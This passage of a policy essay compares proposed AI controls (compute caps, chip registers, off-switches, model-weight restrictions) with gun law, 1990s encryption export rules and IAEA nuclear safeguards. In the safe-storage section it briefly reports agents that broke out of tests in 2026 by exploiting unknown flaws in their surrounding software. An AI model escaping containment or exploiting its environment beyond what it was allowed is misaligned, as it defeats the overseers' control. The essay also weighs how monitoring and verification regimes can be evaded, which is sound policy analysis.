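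Some people fear that enforcement would require mass surveillance. Aguirre replies that the chip supply chain is so concentrated that a few large companies could do most of the enforcement, and that monitors could count operations without seeing data or models. This reply is more persuasive for Aguirre's high caps than for MIRI's agreement, under which inspectors would read training code and data and governments would keep track of individual researchers. Ansari considers the conflict between privacy and verification fundamental, though better technology could reduce it.

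A government could abuse the same powers to favour large companies or silence opponents, and a country that controlled remote off-switches could use them against its rivals. One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Scher and colleagues argue that the current race is more dangerous than the agreement, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This assumes that someone will soon build a superintelligence and be able to control it. Even if they are right, the agreement would need safeguards, because a dictator could misuse a register of chips and researchers.

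Finally, rival states may refuse. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose starting with modest steps such as sharing information, and offering members access to chips that other countries could not buy. Countries that did not pause would face sanctions, and Barnett says extreme cases might require military force. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, as evidence that rivals can agree to verification. He considers refusal reversible, but algorithms would keep improving and developers would keep releasing models while governments negotiated.

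## Firearms regulation as a precedent

Training caps and chip registers are meant to prevent most people from ever obtaining a dangerous technology. American gun law instead allows most adults to buy guns and requires dealers to check whether a buyer is prohibited. Because states have changed their gun laws at different times, researchers can compare deaths before and after a change, which nobody can yet do for most AI controls. Writers have used the comparison with guns to argue both for and against restricting AI.

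### A licence to own a computer

Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, asked whether people should need a licence to own a computer, as they do for a gun. Dobrev reasoned that using a dangerous thing takes much less skill than making it. A child can't build a machine gun but can fire one, and teenagers break into computers with published exploits they couldn't have found themselves. Similarly, if researchers released advanced AI as open-source software, irresponsible people could use it without the skill to build it.

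A program needs a computer to run, so Dobrev wanted to restrict computers as well. He favoured locked computers that run only approved programs, as many smartphones do, and predicted that owning an unlocked one would become a serious crime. He also wanted AI papers to appear in classified journals that only vetted people could read.

His point about skill has held up, since people who could never train a model now run agents on downloaded ones. But his remedy is far too broad, because hardly any household computer can run a leading model. A limit on large clusters of AI chips would cover the relevant machines with much less intrusion. His own example of imperial China also counts against him, since he says that ordinary people there were forbidden to own weapons and learned to fight with their hands, sticks and farm tools instead.

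Gun-rights writers draw the opposite lesson. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI development. The essay concedes that such rules might work for a while, because a data centre is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But it argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that 3D-printed guns have already shown that rules for big manufacturers can't contain a technology forever. It predicts that someone will do advanced AI research in a basement once that becomes possible.

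The essay's alternatives include keeping AI away from power plants and weapons, and limiting the resources a program can reach. These are also access controls, but they restrict the program instead of its buyer, much like the minimum access that Stix and colleagues recommend. The essay also gives too little weight to the temporary effect it concedes, since a delay of a few years could be worthwhile if defenders used it well.

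### How American gun control works

Federal law requires anyone in the business of selling guns to hold a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A customer at a licensed dealer shows identification and signs a form declaring that they are the actual buyer and that nothing, such as a serious criminal conviction, legally bars them from having a gun. The dealer sends the details to the FBI or a state agency, which searches criminal and other records and usually replies within minutes.

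Manufacturers mark each gun with a serial number. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the ATF can ask the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received it, and follow the records to the first retail buyer. The United States has no national register of gun owners, so the ATF often cannot trace the gun any further. Some states also require buyers to get a permit from the police or another authority before buying a gun, often by applying in person and giving fingerprints.

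People get around background checks in several ways. Federal law doesn't require sellers who aren't in the business of selling guns to run a check, although some states do. In a straw purchase, someone who can pass the check buys a gun for someone who can't. Thieves avoid the check altogether. According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, unlicensed dealing by private persons featured in about 41% of the agency's trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021.

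Alper and Beatty (2019) reported a federal survey of prisoners who had a gun during their crime. Of these, 43% got it on the street or from the underground market, 25% from family or friends, and 6% by theft. Only 7% bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name. Gun-rights groups relied on the survey in a brief to the Supreme Court (Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms, *Amicus Brief*, 2024).

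The 7% figure is weaker evidence against background checks than it seems. If the checks work, people who would fail them will go elsewhere, so few criminals should report buying from a dealer. And most street guns were first sold in a shop. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, cites ATF data showing that police recovered half of 1.7 million traced crime guns within three years of their first retail sale. This suggests that traffickers bought many of them new.

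### What studies of gun laws have found

RAND has spent a decade reviewing research on gun policy. In January, RAND (2026) announced the last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies of 18 kinds of policy, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND grades the evidence for each effect. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) calls evidence "limited" when at least one sound study found a significant effect and no equally strong study contradicted it. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* requires at least two such studies for "moderate" evidence. For "supportive", the top grade, it requires either three studies that point the same way and draw on at least two independent data sets, or a rigorous experiment. RAND warns that the grades compare gun policies with one another, and that even evidence with the top grade is weaker than the evidence in better-developed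 fields.

RAND finds moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce firearm homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). RAND finds limited evidence that purchase permits reduce homicides, though it has more confidence in that evidence than before.

Permits received the limited grade even though some estimates of their effect are very large. Connecticut began requiring them for handguns in 1995. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that linked the law to a 40% fall in the firearm homicide rate. The researchers used data from 1984 to 2005 and drew on 39 other states to build a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average chosen to resemble the real state before the law. They treated the gap between the two after 1995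 as the law's effect. A simpler method, which compares Connecticut's change over time with the change in other states, showed a smaller reduction. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) followed the state through 2017 and estimated a fall of about 28%.

Missouri did the reverse and repealed its permit law in 2007. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) estimated that the repeal raised the firearm homicide rate by 23% through 2010, or about one extra death a year per 100,000 people, with no change in other homicides. McCourt and colleagues put the increase at about 47% over a longer period. The economist John Lott objected that Missouri's murder rate was rising relative to the rest of the country before the repeal.

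Such objections are hard to settle when so few states have changed their laws. For example, *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* could compare Missouri with only nine states that had kept their permit laws throughout. A synthetic state can also be a poor match. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* studied suicides among young people and found that the rate of suicide without guns among young adults in Missouri had already risen above the synthetic state's rate in 2006, so something besides the permit law was changing.

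States that adopt permits also tend to differ from other states before they do so. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* examined seven states that introduced permits for all firearms, and found that their firearm homicide rates were already much lower than elsewhere. In about half of them, the rates had also been changing at a somewhat different pace. Deaths fell with a permit law in Connecticut and rose without one in Missouri, so the direction of these results is fairly convincing, but the exact percentages are not.

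Gun-rights critics have also challenged RAND itself. AmmoLand's *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND’s Gun Policy Report* (2026) objects that a billionaire couple's foundation has funded the project since 2018. That is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't identify a mistake in any of the studies. NRA-ILA's *Anti-Gun Research Methods* (2018), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, pointed out that RAND considered the effect of background checks on private gun sales uncertain. This was correct at the time, but RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised its rating of the evidence to moderate. County Health Rankings' *Universal firearm background checks* notes that universal checks may reduce firearm homicides in medium and large cities but not in suburbs and rural areas.

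RAND's strongest evidence concerns child-access prevention laws, which don't restrict buyers. These laws make gun owners responsible for keeping their guns away from children, usually by locking the guns up. RAND finds supportive evidence that they reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. Napoletano adds that the effect is clearest where the law penalises careless storage whether or not a child gets hold of the gun.

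### Guns made at home

People in the United States may generally make a gun for their own use without a licence or a serial number. This mattered little when making one required a workshop and some skill. Then companies began selling kits that anyone could finish, and 3D printers let people make the main parts from a downloaded file. Police call these guns privately made firearms, but most people call them ghost guns.

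The dispute over gun files began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published plans for a printable pistol. *Forbes* reported that people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The company complied and later sued, but other people already had copies and kept sharing them. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026), a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department allowed the company to publish its plans, but a federal judge declared the deal illegal the following year.

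The Commerce Department does not usually control exports of published software, but it made an exception in 2020 when it took over export controls on most civilian guns. A file that someone can feed straight into a printer or milling machine to make a gun's frame stays under export control even if it is on the open internet. Governments could write a similar exception for model weights.

Kits caused far more trouble than files. They typically contained a nearly finished frame or receiver, the part the law treats as the gun, along with everything needed to complete it. Because sellers didn't count these parts as firearms, they ran no background checks and kept no records. The Trace (2024) reported that buyers could assemble many kits in under half an hour. It also reported that one company, Polymer80, had made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes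 from 2017 to 2021.

Since August 2022, the ATF has counted a kit or unfinished frame as a firearm if someone can readily complete it, so the seller must have a licence, add a serial number and run a background check. Sales dropped sharply, even though anyone who could lawfully own a gun could still buy a kit and build it at home. The kit maker Polymer80, which also faced lawsuits, had effectively shut down by 2024. The decline suggests that avoiding the check had been much of the kits' appeal.

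The effect on crime guns is harder to judge because the ATF's totals include conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one. Recoveries of these devices nearly doubled in 2023, so the last column excludes them.

| Year | Privately made firearms recovered and traced | Conversion devices among them | Without conversion devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
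| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The official total rose by only 1% in the first full year of the rule, after rising by 41% the year before. Excluding conversion devices, it fell by about 11%. The real fall may have been larger, because police were still learning to recognise and report these guns, which raises the count.

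City figures mostly agree. The Trace collected police counts showing that recoveries fell from 516 to 347 in Baltimore between 2022 and 2023, from 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh and from 436 to 400 in New York. In Chicago, however, the Tribune reported that police have recovered about 400 a year for several years, despite a state law that took effect in 2022.

The decline in ghost gun recoveries can't be attributed entirely to the federal rule, because California and other states also passed their own laws, cities sued manufacturers, and murders fell nationwide. In California, recoveries began to fall in 2022, and the federal rule covered only the last four months of that year. A general decline in crime would also have reduced recoveries of ordinary guns with serial numbers, but those stayed fairly stable in the state. Ghost gun recoveries there fell by more than 23% from 2021 to 2023 in The Trace's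 count, or by 28% according to Smoking Gun, a site run by Everytown.

Some people switched from kits to 3D printing. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the ATF found that the trade in kits fell by 36% from 2022 to 2023 while the use of 3D printers increased. Everytown reports that recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% from 2022 to 2024 while recoveries of printed guns rose. In one ATF case, a convicted felon in Wisconsin was printing guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. One was a plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-standard metal detector. But The Trace (2025) found that kits accounted for the vast majority of the more than 92,000 ghost guns recovered from 2017 to 2023, so printing started from a low level.

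Laws may also achieve little without enforcement. Former ATF officials who support tighter rules said in the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* that bans were unlikely to reduce gun violence much without aggressive prosecution of traffickers and illegal owners.

### The rule in court

The Supreme Court upheld the kit rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 allowed the ATF to regulate at least some easily completed kits and unfinished frames. The case concerned only what Congress had authorised, so it left constitutional objections open.

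In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas accepted two of those objections, according to TechSpot. The ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and cost, to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a part. O'Connor ruled that people could not tell from this test when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm. He also held that the rule violated the Second Amendment because Americans had made their own guns since colonial times. The order stops the government from enforcing these parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and present or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, so other people can gain the same protection by joining the foundation.

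Supporters of gun control have also challenged the rule. The day after TechSpot's report, Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*, reported that a suit over the rule by California and the campaign group Giffords had failed.

Even the licensing of gun dealers is now in question. In *United States v. Deare* (19 November 2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers the sale of firearms. It sent a challenge to the licensing law back to the trial court, which must now consider whether the law fits the country's history of gun regulation. The US Constitution does not mention a right to own computer chips, so the government should have more freedom to license chip sales than gun sales. However, publishing software is a form of speech and may have stronger protection.

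The vagueness ruling is more directly relevant to AI. A legislator who wanted to restrict "agent software" or "dangerous models" would have to specify when ordinary code or an ordinary model became restricted, and a list of factors to weigh might fail for the same reason as the ATF's. A compute threshold is clear, though it has other faults.

### What carries over to AI

Each gun measure has a rough counterpart among AI controls.

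| Gun measure | Closest AI control | Evidence from guns | Reasonable inference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check by a dealer | Customer check by a cloud company | Moderate | Refusing some customers can reduce harm even if others get around the check |
| Check on private sales | Customer check by resellers | Moderate | Resellers are worth covering |
| Purchase permit | List of approved users, as for Claude Mythos 5 | Limited | Vetting in advance may help, by an unknown amount |
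| Serial number and tracing | Chip register or agent ID | Leads police to the first buyer | Helps find an operator after the harm |
| Rule on kits | Removing dangerous open models from popular download sites | Recoveries levelled off or fell, for several reasons | Losing the easy route may put off casual users |
| Safe-storage law | Duty to limit and secure what an agent can reach | Supportive | Owners' precautions deserve as much attention as buyers' identities |

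The kit rule is the best evidence that controls can still work once files are public. Files for printing guns had been online for nine years when the rule took effect, yet most people who made untraceable guns were still using kits. Printing a gun takes a machine, time and some skill, and few kit users seem to have switched to it right away. Running a leading open model also takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so controls on more convenient ways to use AI could stop many people who could, in theory, run an open model themselves.

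The effect would probably fade faster with AI. Each printed gun takes hours of work and more material, but a model can be copied almost for free, and the copy works as well as the original. One skilled person can also put a model on a server and let thousands of unskilled people use it, which isn't possible with a gun.

Legislators have responded to 3D-printed guns by regulating printers instead of design files. TechSpot reports that California's Assembly has passed a bill requiring 3D printers to include software that blocks gun parts. The requirement resembles Dobrev's locked computers and the controls Gomes wants to build into AI chips. Printer software can at least examine the shape of a part, but a control on a chip would have far less information to use, because the chip does the same kinds of arithmetic whether an agent is breaking into a network or testing the network's defences.

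Gun laws also depend on fear of punishment. A straw buyer who lies on the federal form risks prison, and police may trace the gun back to the buyer through its serial number. The threat of prison gives an AI agent no such reason to hold back. Training may make it avoid certain actions, but a new criminal law doesn't change an existing model. The threat can still deter people around the agent, such as its operator or someone paid to open a cloud account for it, who would be the equivalent of a straw buyer.

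Unlike a gun dealer, a cloud company can still cut a customer off after the sale. For agents on rented machines, a mediocre identity check combined with good monitoring might therefore achieve more than the same check does for guns.

The gun studies measure average harm, usually deaths per 100,000 people. A law that stops one criminal in ten from getting a gun will save some lives, because each gun does a limited amount of damage and needs somebody to fire it. The same reasoning applies to AI harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, but not to an agent that can copy itself. Stopping nine out of ten releases of such an agent may achieve little if the tenth spreads as far as all ten would have. The evidence on background checks and permits does not show that they can prevent a single rare event, and Napoletano notes that even for mass shootings, RAND found only limited evidence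 for a few policies.

The evidence on safe storage of firearms seems more relevant to the agents that broke out of tests in 2026. In both cases, the owner had lawfully obtained something dangerous, and the harm came from leaving it where someone or something else could use it. But a locked gun cabinet only has to keep out a child, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. Operators would therefore need much stronger safeguards, and they can't use RAND's grade to determine how strong.

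Finally, both kinds of control arrived after the technology had spread. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned 393 million guns in 2017. According to the ATF, licensed American manufacturers made about 9.5 million more in 2023, or little more than 2% of that stock. Controls on new sales can still matter, because the traces suggest that traffickers often prefer new guns. They should matter more for AI, because people who want the most capable agent have little use for a model from 2023, whereas a well-kept pistol from 1980 is about as deadly as a new one. A limit on new releases would therefore affect the most dangerous part of the supply.

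## Encryption software and nuclear material as precedents

People who argue about AI controls often cite encryption software and nuclear material, usually for opposite conclusions. The United States spent the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption software from foreigners and largely gave up in 2000. International inspectors have kept accounts of civil nuclear material since the 1960s. Chips, model weights and agent software differ too much for either precedent to fit all three.

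### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1983, the State Department controlled all exports of it under the same rules as weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would eventually be able to read fewer foreign messages, so it would be unfair to judge the controls by whether they permanently stopped encryption from spreading.

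From 1992, companies could export mass-market software under lighter rules if its keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a machine testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take the same machine about 3 × 10^26 times as long. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could generally get licences for stronger products.

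In June 1991, someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a strong encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, to Usenet discussion groups. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years for possibly exporting it illegally, though he said he had not put it on the internet. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, the prosecutors declined to give reasons and warned people not to interpret the decision as a change of policy. PGP had been public for more than four years by then, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already distributed.

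The rules also treated the same code differently depending on whether it was printed or on disk. In 1994, officials decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence but a diskette with the same programs could not, even though a foreign reader could type in the programs from the book. President Clinton moved licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996. The department kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

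### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He designed Snuffle to show that this distinction was absurd by turning a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the program, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper.

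Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled for the first time that source code counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision against the export rules by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code for one another to read, much as economists draw graphs. The rules required them to get a licence before publishing, and officials could refuse it on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Cases that reached the President had no firm deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

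This ruling gives today's AI developers less support than it might appear to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that they were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because the judge found he had no standing to sue. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on the government, but it left no binding appeals ruling that requiring a licence to publish code is unconstitutional.

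### Why the controls gave way, and what they achieved

Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 less than two years earlier. At least 167 used strong ciphers. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption made up at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls were also costing American companies sales of other software.

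Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, helped pay for this survey. Its count of products also doesn't measure how many people used them. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised. As late as 2001, the U.S. Department of Commerce maintained that encryption controls could be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

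In 2000, the US Commerce Department lifted most of its export controls on encryption. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security), let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments needed a licence unless the product was a retail one, and the embargoes on seven countries stayed in place. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they emailed the bureau the code's web address. Under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.

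The controls still achieved some of the delay their designers wanted. PGP had been free online since 1991, yet years later Brokat built a business on the weakness of the encryption in ordinary browsers. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and the controls limited that encryption even though they could not stop a determined person from getting something stronger. There was a similar pattern with homemade guns when buyers could no longer get easy-to-assemble kits.

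The weak export versions also lasted much longer than the law that produced them. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that in a March 2015 scan, 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains still supported a 1990s export-grade method of agreeing on keys. Modern browsers never requested this method, but an attacker between the browser and the website could alter the browser's opening message to request it, and the browser would not detect the switch in the reply. After a week of preparatory calculations for each of the two most common sets of numbers the sites used, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

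A measure aimed at foreigners was therefore exposing anyone who visited those sites, including Americans, fifteen years after the rules changed. Governments that want a remote off-switch in every AI chip should consider this risk, because if attackers learned to operate the switch, the chips would remain vulnerable for as long as they were in use.

### Why enrichment is the chokepoint for a bomb

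A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Power stations typically use fuel with about 4% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer around 90%. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant separates them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Building such a plant takes years and requires specialised parts. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

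Enriching uranium for power station fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves seven in 175, or 4%, the level used in fuel, and removing another 167 leaves seven in eight, close to the 90% used in bombs. By the industry's standard measure of separation effort, reaching 4% takes about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Inspectors therefore have to watch civil plants closely.

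The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material through inspections and accounts that it calls safeguards. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts.

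| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, such as power-station fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

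These figures set the detection goals. At each plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period, whether all at once or gradually. They also want to detect a sudden diversion soon enough to act on it, so they check material that could be made into a bomb within days more often than material that would take months.

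To account for nuclear material, inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Fuel rods are easy to count, but powders and liquids stick to pipes, and every measurement has some error. With a 1% error, the accounts of a reprocessing plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen anything. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples from the plant's surroundings.

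A state might try to deceive nuclear inspectors by falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that chip smugglers used dummy servers in a similar way.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the quantities are about eight times too high and should be 1 kg for plutonium and roughly 3 kg for highly enriched uranium. If that is right, a plant could meet the official goal while losing enough material for several bombs.

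### What the safeguards caught and missed

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and let the IAEA check its nuclear material accounts. Safeguards don't fully explain this record, because many states that could have built a bomb had an ally's protection or saw no need for nuclear weapons.

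Most states have agreed to safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. However, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, inspectors covered only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state under full safeguards may also withdraw material from them for some military uses, such as submarine fuel.

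Iraq exposed another weakness, which was that the IAEA concentrated on checking the sites and material that states declared. Iraq had accepted full safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded with a reform programme in 1993 and a model agreement in 1997 that requires states to report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access. The agency now tries to judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

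Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors could not solve the problem, and North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

The network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round the safeguards by trading in knowledge and equipment. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and helped the country build its enrichment plant. He later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen and workshops in several countries. Exporting countries had agreed on which nuclear equipment to control, but many of the parts had ordinary uses and the network could order them separately. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya,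 and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

Libya had also bought a bomb design from the network, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Stolen plans spread quickly, but the plants were slow and difficult to build, which gave governments years to find them.

### Whether chips are like uranium

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how three types of nuclear agreement worked and concluded that, with preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI development need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would first need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. They would also need to start inspections early, under an incomplete system, and have the legal powers to close its gaps quickly later. Baker was mainly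 considering development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, rejects the comparison. The writer, who advised the American government on its chip export controls, argues that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Governments can watch the uranium and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so strict control of them would intrude on all the people and businesses whose work runs on them. After months of searching, thedavidsj found no technical way to block only the dangerous uses and doubts that one exists.

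The disagreement is partly about two different tasks, tracking where chips are and restricting what they may do. Inspectors can track chips by counting them, without looking at anyone's data. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. Such controls don't require monitoring everyone's computing, and thedavidsj accepts that some export controls and customer checks are justified. The objection is much stronger against rules about what chips may do. Missing plutonium is alarming whoever has it, but a chip can be used to attack a hospital while it sits in its rack, and a count would not detect that.

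By the IAEA's timetable, turning power-station fuel into bomb parts takes at least three months, so inspectors can visit periodically and still hope to be in time. A server that analyses X-rays can start running a hostile agent within minutes, as soon as someone loads the files. Scheduled visits could not catch that, so a regulator would need the kind of continuous monitoring that worries thedavidsj. Training is slower. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about a month to perform 10^25 operations, so weekly inspections would give inspectors several chances to notice.

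Chips and nuclear material also differ in the amounts inspectors would have to track. If 10,000 chips counted as the significant quantity for training a frontier model, inspectors would be looking for something the size of a large building. But running one copy of Kimi K3 takes 32 chips, and smaller models need eight. Chip companies ship millions of chips a year, so records would have to be almost perfect to catch the loss of eight. Physics also sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, whereas a cap on training would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

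thedavidsj also fears the power that a worldwide chip authority would hold, and thinks it could help to create a permanent authoritarian society. The nuclear precedent gives only limited reassurance here. IAEA inspectors report what they find and cannot switch off a country's reactors, while some AI proposals include remote off-switches. Governments could copy the inspections without the switches, but would then face the North Korean problem of discovering a violation and having no easy way to stop it.

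States would also have to want an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that countries are most willing to give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them, which helps explain why they banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. AI is valuable to armies and almost every industry. But Lamberth and Scharre note that agreements are easier when few countries have to join and there is something physical to verify, and they list limits on computing hardware as one possible method. Both conditions favour controls on large training clusters over controls on agents.

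### Weights and agent software

Published weights are much closer to PGP than to uranium. Anyone can copy them, foreign developers release their own, and current American law generally does not restrict published software, which eventually came to include encryption. Nuclear accounting methods don't help even with weights that a company keeps secret. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the material is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a weights file, because the original is still there. The IAEA can also stop tracking material once it has been consumed or diluted beyond recovery, whereas nobody can similarly prove that every copy of a model is gone.

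The nearest nuclear equivalent to model weights is the bomb design that Khan's network sold to Libya, but the comparison understates the risk from weights. Libya still lacked fissile material, which almost nobody would sell it, while someone with a weights file can usually rent the chips to run it.

The encryption precedent fits model weights imperfectly too. One student wrote Snuffle, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a government has far fewer developers to regulate. PGP ran on a home computer, while the strongest open models still need a server. Someone who obtained a good cipher in the 1990s could use it to protect messages for decades, so a single leak did lasting damage to the controls. Leaked weights also remain usable, but newer models overtake them within months.

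Encryption also mostly protects the person using it, and its spread made online banking and shopping safer. Open models help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, but an attacker can use the same model to do harm directly. Governments may therefore have a better reason to restrict some model weights than they had to restrict PGP.

Free-speech law might give governments more room to restrict model weights than encryption source code. In its encryption ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit based its reasoning on source code, which people write for others to read. It expressed no opinion on object code, which computers execute. Weights look more like object code because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them helps others check a developer's work, so a court could reasonably decide either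 way.

Agent software is ordinary source code, so the encryption precedent applies to it almost completely. A programmer can print a basic agent loop on a few pages, as Bernstein could print Snuffle, and a licence requirement would raise the same constitutional objections. Bernstein built a controlled program around an uncontrolled hash function, and anyone can similarly build an agent from a model, a command line and a few lines of code that pass text between them. To restrict the finished agent, a government would also have to restrict those parts, most of which are in everyday use on ordinary computers.
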